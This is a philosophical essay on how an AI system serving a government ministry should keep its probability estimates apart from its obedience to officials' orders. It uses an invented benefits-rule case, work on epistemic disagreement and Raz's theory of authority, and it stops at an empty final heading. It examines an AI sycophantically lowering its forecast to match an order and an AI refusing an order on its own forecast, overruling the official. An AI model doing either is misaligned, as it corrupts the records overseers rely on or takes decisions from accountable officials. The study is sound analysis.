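# Separating Belief from Obedience in AI Systems That Serve Governments

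## Two questions after a disagreement with an official

Governments use AI systems to check claims, match records and make or recommend decisions about individual people. A capable system will sometimes have good grounds for thinking that an official's instruction rests on a mistake. There are then two questions, what the system should believe about the matter in dispute and what it should do about the instruction, and answering the first does not answer the second.

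An invented case shows how the two questions differ. A benefits ministry runs an AI system that processes claims, and a deputy minister orders it to apply a new income-matching rule to 10,000 cases. The system assigns a probability, or credence, of 0.80 to the claim that the rule will wrongly stop many payments. The deputy minister's credence is 0.30. Both value the outcome at +5 if the rule works, −10 if it fails, and 0 if it is not applied.

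The system puts the chance of failure at 0.80, which gives applying the rule an expected value of 0.20 × 5 − 0.80 × 10, or −7. The deputy minister puts it at 0.30, which gives 0.70 × 5 − 0.30 × 10, or +0.5. The break-even chance of failure is one in three, so her estimate only narrowly favors applying the rule. Had she put the chance at 0.35, the expected value would have been −0.25. Which of them should decide is a separate question, but they disagree about a fact, and she has good reason to want the system's estimate of it.

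### What belief means for an AI system

Philosophers disagree about whether a language model can believe anything. *Are language models rational?* (2024) divides the problem into two questions. The first is whether a model's internal states represent the world that its training text describes, or whether the model only predicts text reliably. The second is whether states that do represent the world are also beliefs, which are judged by whether they are true. By that standard, whether the figure of 0.80 is good or bad depends on what the rule does to payments, regardless of what the deputy minister would prefer to hear.

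In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that a model could track the truth as a means to predicting text, much as humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive success, track the truth in some domains as a by-product. Sceptics who say that a model knows nothing because it only predicts the next word are, they argue, confusing its goal with its means. They propose four requirements for a belief-like state, each a matter of degree. It should be accurate on questions where one would expect the model to be right, coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations, uniform across subjects, and in use, meaning that it helps to determine the output. They look for such states with probes, which are small separate programs that decode a model's internal activity. Probes have proved fragile. In earlier tests by Herrmann and Levinstein, the accuracy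 of one set fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent when the sentences included negations.

Outward behaviour is now firmer evidence of what a model believes than it was in 2024. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 500 cases in each of three fields: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked for three probability judgements and 13 yes-or-no decisions. They tested whether a single number per case, read as the model's degree of belief, could predict held-back outputs. For highly capable models, it ranked those outputs correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons, where chance would give 50. Simply asking the best models for a probability recovered over 90 per cent of that predictive power. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

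Some of the decisions in that study have the same structure as the ministry's. In one version, the instructions stated that missing the event would be twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies acting once the probability passes one in three. The strongest of three models that Smolin and Wilder compared in detail acted close to the thresholds in its instructions, while weaker ones shifted with the wording. So a model can keep the same probability estimate while its decisions change with its instructions, which is the least that separating belief from obedience requires. However, the instructions varied only the stakes and the threshold. No official told the model to act against its own estimate, and every task was a single decision.

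For government work, it is enough to define an AI system's belief as the estimate it gives consistently when asked neutrally and relies on in its other work. This definition assumes nothing about inner experience. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty in models, similarly asks a model about the same proposition three times without pressure, checks the answers for consistency, and compares them with what the model states under pressure. Repetition matters because, in the two models Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half the variation in answers to the same case depended on the reasoning the model happened to write beforehand. A single reply of 0.80 is therefore weak evidence of a settled view.

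An auditor should look for evidence of the system's belief in its "other work", for instance in its forecast of how many claimants will appeal. If that forecast assumes a failure rate in line with 0.80, the system still holds its view. If every action counted as evidence of belief, applying the income-matching rule would show that the system expected the rule to succeed, and obeying while disagreeing would be impossible by definition.

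### Authority over belief and authority over action

An official can have two kinds of authority over a subordinate, theoretical and practical. Theoretical authority gives a reason to believe something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates it with a doctor, whose diagnosis is a reason to believe that one has the illness. Practical authority gives a reason to act. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a reason to drive no faster than 55, even for a driver who thinks 65 is perfectly safe on that road. Philosophers call such reasons content-independent because their force comes from the body that set the limit, regardless of whether 55 is the right number. The same entry notes that the state requires conformity but no particular motive. A driver can therefore campaign for a limit of 65 and still comply fully by keeping to 55.

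The deputy minister may have both kinds of authority. If her 0.30 reflects a pilot study that the system has not seen, her estimate has the kind of authority that a doctor's advice has for a patient. Her order has the kind that a speed limit has. Different people can easily hold the two kinds. A statistician in another department may know far more about matching errors but have no power to give orders, and a minister in her first week may have that power without the knowledge.

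Some philosophers reject the division. They find the idea of practical authority incoherent and treat political authorities as, at best, theoretical authorities on what duties people have. On their view, the deputy minister's order would be evidence that the system ought to apply the rule. But a duty to apply the rule implies little about how many payments the rule will wrongly stop. Joseph Raz's theory of authority, the most relevant one here, also concerns reasons for action.

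### The four combinations

The system can keep or revise its estimate, and it can comply or refuse.

| | Applies the rule | Declines to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps its estimate of 0.80** | The official's decision stands, and the ministry has a warning | The ministry has a warning, but the system has overruled the official |
| **Revises it towards 0.30** | Sound if she supplied evidence; sycophancy if the order alone caused the change | Below one in three, the refusal needs a ground other than the forecast |

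If the system keeps its estimate and applies the rule, the deputy minister still makes the decision, and she and anyone who reviews it can compare the system's forecast with her own. This is separation, which means carrying out an order while keeping, and honestly reporting, the view that it is mistaken. The drawback is that, on the system's own figures, the ministry should expect a loss of 7, and people who depend on their payments will bear much of it. Persistence is also not a virtue in itself. If the deputy minister produces good contrary evidence and the system still reports 0.80, it has made an ordinary error of judgement, even if it behaves properly.

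Refusing on the basis of the same 0.80 would avoid that expected loss, and refusal is the right response to some orders, such as one that the official has no power to give. But a forecast alone does not give the system the right to decide. In *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation*, Estlund argues that even if there are truths about politics and some people know them better than others, those people may have no moral basis to rule, because reasonable citizens may decline to surrender their judgement to them. An AI system has a weaker claim than these experts because it is not a citizen. A defender of refusal could answer that withholding help is much less than ruling, and that the ministry can still apply the rule by hand, though this may be impractical with 10,000 cases to process.

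Revising and complying is proper when the system has a reason to revise that bears on the forecast. If the deputy minister shows it a pilot in which the rule stopped very few payments wrongly, its estimate ought to fall, and once the estimate is below one in three, they no longer disagree about what to do. If she only repeats the order and the estimate drops to 0.30, that is sycophancy, which means moving towards another person's view without evidence that justifies the move. (Her own estimate of 0.30 may deserve some weight as an informed opinion; how much is a question for the theory of disagreement.) Of the four results, sycophantic agreement is the hardest to detect afterwards, because a later reader of the file would find both parties agreeing on +0.5 and no trace of the −7.

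It sounds perverse for a system to revise its estimate and still refuse, and sometimes it is. But if the estimate falls only from 0.80 to 0.50, the expected value is still −2.5, and a refusal rests on the same kind of forecast as before and faces the same objection. If the estimate falls to 0.30, the forecast favours the rule, and a refusal needs some other ground. For example, it may be that only parliament can change who receives the benefit, in which case the deputy minister's order would be invalid however well the rule worked.

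### Why the difference matters in government

The deputy minister answers to a minister, and the minister to parliament and the voters. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that the democratic legitimacy of bureaucracies depends on their ability to attribute responsibility correctly, and that all the human agents in them must answer to elected officials. It treats AI systems as parts of the institution and keeps responsibility with the humans. A system that refused every order it estimated had more than a one-in-three chance of failing would disrupt this arrangement. Benefits policy would depend on whoever had built and tuned the system's forecasts, and voters could not dismiss anyone for the result.

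Accountability also requires information. Executives, legislatures and courts cannot supervise every administrative act, as *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) points out, so they depend on rules, documentation, review and the chance to contest decisions. Governments have begun to extend these controls to AI through impact assessments, transparency registers and logging requirements. The resulting records are only as reliable as the estimates in them. A minister deciding whether to extend the income-matching rule, an auditor asking whether anyone foresaw the errors, and a court hearing a claimant's appeal all need the system's original estimate of 0.80. If the system had lowered it to 0.30 to match the order, the record would only repeat the deputy minister's opinion. The paper adds that democratic erosion now often proceeds through formally lawful means, which makes an honest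 internal estimate valuable even when the order is lawful and the system carries it out.

### Kant, Rousseau and Wollheim

Kant argued in *An Answer to the Question*, his 1784 essay on enlightenment, that one may argue and still obey. He separated the use of reason in a civil post, which he called private, from the use that anyone may make of it as a scholar addressing the reading public. An officer on duty must carry out an order without quibbling about its usefulness, but may later publish criticisms of the military service. A citizen must pay a tax but may write that it is unjust. Obedience has a limit, however. A clergyman may teach, in his church's name, doctrines that he does not fully accept, but he must resign if he finds in them something opposed to the essence of religion. An AI system fits this scheme awkwardly because it has no separate role as a scholar and must raise its objections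 within its post, where Kant wanted none. Rousseau had taken the contrary view of dissent two decades earlier. In *Voting*, a chapter of *The Social Contract*, he held that a vote asks citizens whether a proposal conforms to the general will, which each of them shares as a member of the state. If the result goes against me, he wrote, it proves "neither more nor less than that I was mistaken". The majority is then a theoretical authority as well as a practical one, provided that the general will still resides in it. Estlund objects that this requires the outvoted to surrender their moral judgement, which nobody may expect of a citizen. Rousseau's reasoning applies less well to the ministry case, since one official's order contains no count of other people's opinions.

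In 1962, Richard Wollheim described a puzzle about outvoted citizens who do not change their minds. A democrat thinks that policy A ought to be enacted. She also thinks that whatever the majority chooses ought to be enacted, and the majority chooses B, which is incompatible with A. She now seems to think that both ought to be enacted. "How can the citizen accept the machine's choice", Wollheim asks in a passage quoted in *A Resolution of Wollheim's Paradox* (1993), where the machine is the democratic procedure. González-Ricoy, in *Democratic Legitimacy and the Paradox of Persisting Opposition*, examines two ways of giving up one of the beliefs. If all voters adopt whatever view they expect the majority to hold, there is no majority view to adopt, as when everyone at a restaurant table will order only what most of the others order. If the outvoted comply just because they would lose too much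 by resisting, they would impose A as soon as they had the power. An AI system could fail in either way, by reporting the official's estimates as its own or by complying only while it could not prevail. González-Ricoy's own solution, like that of *Wollheim's paradox of democracy* (1967), is that the democrat is answering one question about which policy is right and another about what to do when a common authority has decided otherwise. In the ministry, "the rule should not be applied" is a verdict on the merits, at −7, and "the rule should be applied" is a verdict on who decides. His argument assumes fair procedures and adequate channels for dissent, and he allows that grave wrongs can override it. A deputy minister's order is several steps removed from any vote, and a system that cannot register an objection lacks the channel for dissent that the argument requires.

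## Working out what to believe

When the deputy minister says she puts the chance of failure at 0.30, the system has information it lacked when it estimated 0.80. Whether it should change its estimate depends on how much evidence her opinion provides.

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem in its simplest form, where the two parties are epistemic peers. Kelly (2006) counts people as peers on a question if they are equals in general virtues such as intelligence and thoroughness, and in their exposure to the relevant evidence and arguments. On conciliatory views, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should usually move a good way towards the peer's opinion, while on steadfast views they may sometimes keep their own opinion, or most of it. The deputy minister and the system have probably seen different evidence, so they are not strictly peers, but most of the arguments also apply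 when one party knows somewhat more than the other.

### Equal weight

In *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) describes two friends who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One becomes confident that each diner owes $43, the other that each owes $45. They have done this many times, and when they disagreed, they were right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more wine tonight. Christensen thinks it clear that the first friend should become less confident of $43 and consider the two answers roughly equally likely. He reaches much the same conclusion about two weather forecasters with equally good records who study the same data and put the chance of rain at 55 and 45 per cent.

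The main argument for this equal weight view comes from Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2006). Two friends judge a long series of horse races without being told who won. Each starts by assuming that the other is an equally good judge. Suppose one of them could reasonably be 70 per cent confident of being right whenever they disagreed. After enough disagreements, he would be almost certain that he was the better judge, although he had learned only that they often disagreed. Elga finds this absurd, even if that friend has in fact judged the races better. A ministry's system could make the same mistake by recording each dispute with an official as a probable error by the official. The record would look like strong evidence that the system was the better judge, but it would rest only on the system's own opinions.

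Elga's rule is more exact than "split the difference". When an adviser disagrees with you, your probability of being right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. "Beforehand" means setting aside your reasoning on the disputed question, and the kind of disagreement includes whatever you have learned about its circumstances. Suppose you know that your friend cannot think straight in the heat, and you would have been 80 per cent confident that she was the one mistaken in a hot-weather dispute. When such a dispute arises, you should be 80 per cent confident that she is mistaken. The rule therefore covers advisers who are better or worse than you, and Elga warns that it does not in general mean averaging two probabilities.

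### Judging the other party without assuming the answer

Elga's rule depends on an estimate of the other party's reliability, and that estimate must not rest on the disputed conclusion. The system may not conclude that the deputy minister is a poor forecaster just because it thinks the government's rule will probably fail and she disagrees. Christensen requires people to assess the possible explanations of a disagreement without relying on their own reasoning about the disputed matter. They should then move towards the other person's view to the extent that their own error seems as good an explanation as the other person's.

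The requirement often allows the system to discount a person's judgment. Parents tend to overrate their children, so a mother's confidence that her son is the best violinist in his school is weak evidence, and one can know this without hearing the boy play. An official who designed a rule and announced it to the press is in a similar position. If the ministry's past forecasts show that sponsors of a policy usually underestimate its errors, the system has a fair reason to give the deputy minister's estimate of 0.30 less weight.

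A harder case for the requirement is a friend who says that each diner owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. It seems reasonable to ignore her, but the natural explanation ("it can't be that much") looks like an appeal to one's own conclusion. Christensen answers that one's confidence comes from a common-sense check, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has evidently not made the check. One is therefore relying on the difference in reliability between the two methods. The system could similarly discount a forecast that implied fewer mismatched records than the tax office already reports, because the deputy minister had plainly not compared the figures.

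Independence can also require a reasoner to lower its confidence in its own conclusion. Christensen imagines a doctor who has just calculated a dose when she learns that someone has given her a drug that causes 99 per cent of people to make mistakes in such calculations. She must have the dose checked, and she cannot reasonably stay confident in it even if she is among the 1 per cent who make no mistakes. Similarly, if an AI system is told that it has performed badly in tests of income matching since its last update, it should become less confident in its forecast of 0.80, even if that forecast was sound.

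### Kelly's objection and the total evidence view

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view discards the evidence the two parties were arguing about. Suppose that you and I study the same material. You give a hypothesis a credence of 0.2, which is what the material supports, while I misread the material and arrive at 0.8. Under the equal weight view, we should both move to 0.5, regardless of what the material supports. But after we compare notes, we still have the original material, plus two new facts about how each of us responded to it. Kelly sees no reason why those two facts should override the original material. He proposes the total evidence view, which holds that a reasonable response depends on both the original evidence and the opinions people have formed about it.

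Kelly adds a case in which the peers are both wrong. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer arrives at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. They average their opinions, and on the equal weight view 0.8 is then the reasonable credence, although neither has a good argument for it. A defender could say that splitting the difference is necessary but not sufficient for a reasonable opinion, so anyone who started by misreading the evidence remains unreasonable. Kelly replies that, in the earlier example, you and I would then hold the same credence of 0.5 on the same total evidence, yet yours would be reasonable and mine would not.

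Replying to an earlier version of Kelly's position, Christensen argues that people who have reasoned well still need to allow for the possibility that they have not. If seventeen expert calculators all arrived at $45, an ordinary diner who stayed fully confident of $43 would be grossly irrational, even if $43 were correct. On this view, ignoring the disagreement is a mistake even for a peer who judged the data correctly, and a second mistake for one who misjudged it. Kelly now accepts a good deal of this. He describes a mathematician who finds a genuine proof of a famous conjecture, shows it to colleagues one by one, and hears from each that it is unsound. Kelly says she should become less certain, although her proof is good. Both philosophers therefore expect a correct reasoner to lose some confidence when enough competent people disagree, but they still dispute whether she may lose less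 because she was correct.

For the ministry, Kelly's standard is easier for a later auditor to apply than for the system to apply at the time. The auditor knows the outcomes and can check whether the files really supported 0.80. The system has only its own reading of the files, and if it misread them once, it is likely to misread them again. Under Kelly's view, the system should still recheck the files, which is useful because a system that only combined the two numbers would never discover that it had misread a date field.

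Kelly also argues that equal weight depends on the strong assumption that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence. If two slightly different credences can both be reasonable, it is unclear why either party should change theirs. Christensen finds the assumption attractive but thinks he can do without it. Even if a range of credences is reasonable, a wide enough gap between two parties is evidence that at least one is outside that range. Only a very permissive standard would count both 0.80 and 0.30 as reasonable for the same set of files.

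*Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise* (Weatherson 2013) raises a further difficulty for the equal weight view. Many able philosophers reject the view, so anyone who holds it seems bound to lose confidence in it. Christensen similarly accepts that he should be less sure of his own paper's conclusions if half of his peers read it carefully and remained unconvinced, and he had no independent reason to blame them. This is uncomfortable, but it hardly shows that one should ignore a colleague's forecast.

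### Can one treat oneself as an instrument?

Much of the appeal of equal weight comes from comparisons with instruments. If my watch reads 4:10 and yours, of the same make and with an equally good record, reads 4:20, it would be silly to prefer mine because it is on my wrist. David Enoch, in *Not Just a Truthometer* (2010), objects that people cannot regard their own judgement this way. I may treat another person as a gauge that is right a certain proportion of the time, but I must use my own judgement to decide how far to trust her, so I cannot treat it as just one more gauge. When we disagree, I think she has got something wrong, which gives me some reason to trust her less on this question. For Enoch, the reason is that she appears to me to be mistaken, and the fact that the belief is my own adds nothing. He still thinks disagreement should often reduce one's confidence.

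Christensen had already answered a similar argument, which he found in Richard Foley and in Kelly's earlier work. He asks two forecasters, before they look at the data, which of them would more likely be mistaken if one said 55 per cent and the other 45. Each would say, from a first-person point of view, that the chances were equal, knowing that by then he would have some convincing-looking reasoning in mind. When they do disagree, each has therefore already allowed for finding his own reasoning convincing. This seems right as far as it goes, but it assumes that the forecasters have a settled view of each other's accuracy, which nobody has in many human disputes.

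An AI system is better placed than most people to take the outside view, because a ministry can score its past forecasts. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). If events that the system put at 0.80 have happened about 80 per cent of the time, it can treat itself for this purpose as an instrument with a known error. Enoch's point still applies, since the system must judge for itself whether its record on housing claims is good evidence of its accuracy in income matching.

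### What the deputy minister's view is worth

Averaging 0.80 and 0.30 gives 0.55. The method is simple but crude, because it ignores how often either party is right. It can also wrongly lower the estimate when an adviser agrees that the rule will probably fail. If a statistician working separately put the chance of failure at 0.70, the estimate would drop from 0.80 to 0.75.

It is better to treat the deputy minister's stated view as a report from a source with a certain accuracy. A credence of 0.80 that the rule is unsound equals odds of 4 to 1 (0.80/0.20). Suppose officials like her are right 70 per cent of the time when they predict whether a rule of this sort will work. The chance that she would call the rule sound is then 0.3 if it is unsound and 0.7 if it is sound. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the ratio of those chances, so the new odds are 4 × 0.3/0.7 = 1.71, or a credence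 of 0.63.

Counting cases gives the same figure and shows how it relates to Elga's rule. Suppose that the system is right in 80 of every 100 forecasts made with this much confidence, and that its errors and hers are independent. In 24 of the 100 cases the system will be right and she will be wrong, and in 14 the reverse will hold. The system is therefore right in 24 of the 38 cases where they disagree, or 63 per cent. This is the probability that Elga asks for, the chance of being right given this kind of disagreement. If her record were as good as the system's, the result would be 50 per cent. Kelly would add that the starting odds must fairly reflect the files. If the files supported only 50 per cent, the odds should have started at 1, and her opinion would bring the credence down to 30 per cent.

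An order alone is much weaker evidence than a stated view, because officials give orders for many reasons besides believing that the policy will work. They may need to honour a coalition agreement, meet a court deadline or keep a campaign promise. Suppose the deputy minister would have given this order with probability 0.9 if the rule were sound and 0.8 if it were unsound. Learning of the order then multiplies the odds that the rule is unsound by 0.8/0.9, so they fall from 4 to 3.56, and the credence falls only from 0.8 to 0.78. If she would have given the order whether or not the rule was sound, the credence should not change.

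| What the system takes into account | Odds of failure | Credence | Expected value of applying the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own evidence only | 4.00 | 0.80 | −7.0 |
| A bare order | 3.56 | 0.78 | −6.7 |
| Her stated view, right 70% of the time | 1.71 | 0.63 | −4.5 |
| Her credence, by simple averaging | 1.22 | 0.55 | −3.25 |

In every row, the rule still looks like a mistake, because its chance of failure is above the break-even point of one in three. The deputy minister's opinion alone would bring the system to that point only if she were right about 89 per cent of the time. These inputs are invented, and a real ministry would have to estimate them from its records, but the exercise makes the system's assumptions about her explicit. It also shows that an order can be strong evidence in a well-run institution. If the ministry tested every rule before issuing it, so that the probability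 of her ordering an unsound one was only 0.1, the same order would lower the system's credence that the rule is unsound to 0.31, just low enough to favour going ahead.

The most useful way for the system to respond to the disagreement is to ask her about it. Her figure of 0.30 summarises what she knows, and the system can learn more from the knowledge itself. If she produces a pilot study and the system revises its forecast to account for it, the system should not lower the forecast again because she also believes the rule will work, unless her belief rests on something besides the pilot. The same applies to her order, which adds almost no further evidence once she has explained that she expects the rule to succeed. The system should also tell her what it has found, because she may not know it either.

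Repeating an order gives the system little or no new evidence. Having given the order on Monday, the deputy minister would very probably give it again on Tuesday whether or not the rule was sound, so the ratio for the second order is close to 1. If the system instead treated each repetition as a fresh order, with the same ratio of 0.8/0.9, its credence would fall from 0.80 to 0.55 after ten repetitions, though it had learned nothing new. Experiments on sycophancy look for this kind of drift. But if she has read the system's forecast between the two orders and tells it that she still disagrees, the system learns that its reasons did not persuade her, which is some new evidence.

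When several officials disagree with the system, how far it should change its view depends on whether they judged independently. Three independent officials, each right 70 per cent of the time, would together lower its credence that the rule will fail from 0.80 to 0.24, so it should then expect the rule to work. Elga accepts the general point that if ninety-nine peers have independently reached a different answer, their judgement should outweigh one's own. But ten officials who have all read the same briefing count as one source, and if the briefing is no more reliable than the deputy minister, the credence should still be 0.63. Treating them as ten independent sources would lower it to less than 0.001. The system also can't strengthen its own side by consulting ten copies of itself, because they are likely to share its mistakes.

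An official's rank matters only as far as it predicts accuracy on the question at hand. A deputy minister may know better than any system how local offices respond to new rules but know very little about duplicate income records. If the ministry has no record of her forecasts, the system should present its 70 per cent figure as a guess and show how the answer changes at 60 or 80.

### When the official is the better judge

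Sometimes the person giving the order really does have more expertise. Linda Zagzebski argues that the expert's belief should then replace my other reasons, not just be given extra weight among them. McMyler (2014), in *Epistemic Authority, Pre-emption, and Normative Power*, quotes her thesis that an authority's belief is "a reason for me to believe p that replaces my other reasons". This replacement is usually called preemption, and she models it on Raz's account of authority over action. She thinks it is justified when I conscientiously judge that I am more likely to form a belief that survives my own careful reflection if I believe what the authority believes than if I work the question out myself.

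The main argument for preemption is about track records. Suppose a specialist in income matching is right 85 per cent of the time, the system is right 80 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 29 cases out of 100, with the specialist right in 17 of those and the system in 12. If the system always adopts her answer, it will be right in 85 cases. If it keeps its own answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, it will be right in only 82 or 83. Weighing her opinion against its own therefore seems only to make the system less accurate.

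The argument is sound for someone who must choose between "it will work" and "it will fail" and gains equally from being right either way, but it is weaker for a system that has to give a probability. Say the specialist thinks that the income-matching rule is sound. Under complete preemption, the system would put the chance of failure at 0.15 and the expected value of applying the rule at +2.75. If it instead combined her view with its own starting odds, it would put the chance of failure at 0.41. She would still be more likely to be right than wrong, but the expected value would fall to −1.2. By discarding its own evidence, the system would hide a risk that matters to the decision.

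A defender of preemption can reply that this counts the system's evidence twice. A good specialist has normally examined the same files, and her opinion already takes them into account. That is often true, and where it is, the independence assumed above fails and her judgement deserves more deference than 0.41 allows. Elga has a precise way of describing the difference. To treat someone as an expert is to adopt her probability outright. To treat her as what he calls a guru is to adopt the probability that she would have if she also knew what one knows oneself:

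P(H | the adviser has P′) = P′(H | X)

Here H is the claim in question, P′ stands for the adviser's probabilities, and X is one's extra information. Elga's example is a person who trusts the weather forecaster completely but has been secretly seeding the clouds. He should ask what chance of rain she would give if she knew about the seeding, rather than adopt her figure of 5 per cent. Similarly, if the system has found that one large employer's records reach the ministry a month late, and the specialist does not know this, it should tell her and ask for a new forecast. Even with this adjustment, Elga thinks that complete deference is rarely right. For example, if a trusted forecaster announced that it would rain eggplants, one would conclude that something had gone wrong with the forecaster.

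McMyler doubts that preemption, at least in Raz's form, makes sense for belief. For Raz, a preemptive reason is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, though the person remains free to think about them. This makes sense for action because one can have reasons to act, or not to act, for a particular reason. But McMyler argues that reasons for belief bear on whether a proposition is true, and "whether to believe this on that ground" is not a proposition that evidence could support. He draws this conclusion tentatively and allows that Zagzebski may have a different notion in mind. His objection also doesn't apply to the claim that the expert's opinion already includes one's own evidence, since that is an ordinary claim about evidence. If he is right, though, the deputy minister can direct the system to leave its forecast out of its decision, but she cannot direct its estimate in the same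 way.

The current debate about preemption and AI is about the reverse case, when people should defer to machines. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the view that a reliable system's output should replace its user's own reasons. He repeats three of critics' objections to deferring to human experts. An expert may have missed something that the layperson knows; a community with bad authorities may never find out that they are bad; and someone who gives up her own grounds for a belief may no longer understand it. Lange thinks all three are more serious with AI systems, whose reasoning is often opaque and whose successes can make them look infallible. He proposes instead that the user defer by default but still take her own reasons into account. She withholds deference if the question lies outside the system's validated domain, if there is evidence of bias or recurring error,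 if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if she has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

These conditions also work quite well when the roles are exchanged. The system can check whether the specialist's record comes from rules like this one, whether her past forecasts lean one way, and whether another specialist has reached a different view. The objection from opacity is weaker here because an official can usually explain herself if asked, though she may be unable to share a confidential reason and her account may leave out what actually persuaded her. Lange's argument also applies to the deputy minister. If the system has the better record on matching errors, she ought by default to take its forecast very seriously, and her 0.30 should rise. Whether expertise can also justify a right to give orders is a separate question.

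### Moral disagreement

Suppose the deputy minister thought a failed rule much less serious than the system does, and valued it at −1 instead of −10. She could then fully accept the forecast of 0.80 and still favour the rule, since 0.20 × 5 − 0.80 × 1 = +0.2. The system moved towards her forecast. Should it also move towards her view of how bad it is to stop people's payments wrongly?

It is hard to find an independent measure of someone's reliability on moral questions. A ministry can count wrongful stops after a year and score everyone's predictions, but the count won't show how bad a wrongful stop was. Elga discusses two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. When Ann sets aside her reasoning on abortion itself, she still has views on whether human beings have souls, when doctors may withhold treatment, and how much rights matter. She thinks Beth is wrong about most of these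 too, so she does not regard Beth as a peer on abortion, and Elga's rule of giving peers' views equal weight does not require her to meet Beth halfway. Critics suggest that Ann should set aside the whole cluster of questions at once. Elga replies that if she did, there would be no definite fact about what she thought of Beth's moral judgement, so his rule would give no verdict. Where two people share most of their moral outlook and differ on a few points, he thinks they should give each other's views significant weight.

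Christensen thinks disagreement is common in morality and politics because the evidence is thin or people respond to it badly, and that this is a reason for everyone to hold their opinions there less firmly. He quotes Peter van Inwagen, who is inclined to think that he must have some insight on political questions that equally able opponents lack and that he cannot communicate to them. Christensen replies that one cannot tell from the disagreement alone which side has the insight.

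For a system that serves a government, Christensen's caution is safer than Elga's rule. Under Elga's rule, people defer most to those whose views on related questions resemble their own. A system that followed it would give less weight to officials whose moral views were further from those its training had produced, and so would in effect favour some governments over others. But the system can be less confident in its own values without adopting the deputy minister's, and being less confident in them has no bearing on its forecast. If she says that the savings are worth the hardship, that gives the system something to consider about the −10, but no reason to think that fewer payments will stop.

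## Deciding whether the order binds, and why

Suppose the deputy minister has explained her view, and the system has given it the weight her record deserves. The system now puts the chance of failure at 0.63, so applying the income-matching rule still has an expected value of −4.5. She still wants it applied. Whether the system should comply depends on whether she has practical authority over it. The source of that authority matters too, because some reasons for obeying an official are also reasons for believing her.

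### Raz's conditions

Joseph Raz's service conception, which he modified and defended in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), holds that authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Under its dependence thesis, officials should base their orders on reasons that already apply to the people who receive them and that bear on what those people do in the circumstances. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, explains this with the example of an arbitrator, whose decision should sum up the merits of the dispute the parties brought to her. The deputy minister's order should likewise rest on matters such as who is entitled to a payment and the consequences of a mistake. She would breach the thesis if she gave the order to please a software supplier.

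Under the normal justification thesis, an official normally has authority over a subject if the subject is likely to satisfy the reasons that already apply to them better by accepting the official's orders as binding and trying to follow them than by ignoring the orders and trying to act on those reasons directly. Raz writes of "complying" with reasons, but Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, prefers "conforming". In Raz's vocabulary, one complies with a reason only by acting for it. A man who visits his grandmother in hospital because he hopes to run into a woman he likes has conformed to his reason to visit her without complying with it. Hershovitz's term suits an AI system, which can do what the ministry's reasons require whether or not it has motives.

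Under Raz's independence condition, no one has authority over matters where it is more important to decide for oneself than to decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists whose instructions would lead a man to better friendships than he would choose alone, though he should still choose his own friends. It is hard to think of a benefits decision that an AI system needs to make for its own sake, so this condition does not prevent the deputy minister from having authority over the system's decisions.

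Raz also requires that the subject be able to know that the authority is legitimate, because orders can't reliably help a subject who can't reliably tell whose orders to follow. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, finds it difficult to establish whether Raz also requires the subject to actually hold a reliable belief that the conditions are met. The difference matters if a ministry keeps a register of who can give which orders and a scored record of its officials' forecasts, but never connects the system to either. The deputy minister's authority would then be knowable, but the system would have no reliable belief about it. A designer can satisfy both readings by giving the system access to these records.

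Finally, authority covers a domain, such as benefits administration, and an order within that domain can bind even if it is somewhat mistaken. But the authority does not extend to any part of the domain where the subject knows that the authority fails the conditions. An official with good judgement about staffing and appeals may have a poor record on data matching, and if the ministry knows this, her authority under the service conception does not cover data matching. The subject must be able to identify the excluded part in advance. "The orders that turn out badly" does not qualify, because finding those orders would mean working out every case afresh.

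### Whose reasons does the order serve?

The service conception assumes that the subject has reasons of its own, and an AI system may have none. The system does not depend on the benefit or pay the taxes that fund it. If no reasons apply to the system, there are none that an order could help it follow.

The natural answer is that the order should serve the reasons of the agency and the public. Much the same is true for a human clerk. She may want to go home early or impress her manager, but the dependence thesis counts only reasons relevant to the action, and for a claim the relevant question is whether the claimant is entitled. She doesn't have to care about the claimant either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Raz regards a duty as a reason that applies to people whatever their desires or goals. The encyclopedia also describes a reading of his theory that requires very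 little inner life of a subject. On this reading, people can act in accordance with a reason that only the authority has thought about, because the authority reliably connects what they do with that reason.

The answer has a problem when the agency and the public want different things. Suppose the ministry wants to report lower spending before an election, and wrongly stopping payments would help. Applying the rule would then serve the ministry but harm the public. So the agency's reasons must come from its legal task, which here is to pay the right people the right amount, and not from a wish to look thrifty.

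The public is also divided, since taxpayers want fewer overpayments and claimants want fewer wrongful stops. The values of +5 and −10 are one way to balance these interests, but someone must be entitled to choose them. The normal justification thesis can't easily settle who, because applying it means comparing how well the system does with and without the order, and that comparison requires the values.

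An official's orders can bind an AI system in a modest sense that doesn't require the system to have a stake in the result. The designer asks whether the agency and the public would do better, judged by the reasons they already have, if the system treated the orders as settling what it does. If so, the designer should build the system to treat them that way, and an auditor can hold it to the same standard.

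### When the system is right more often

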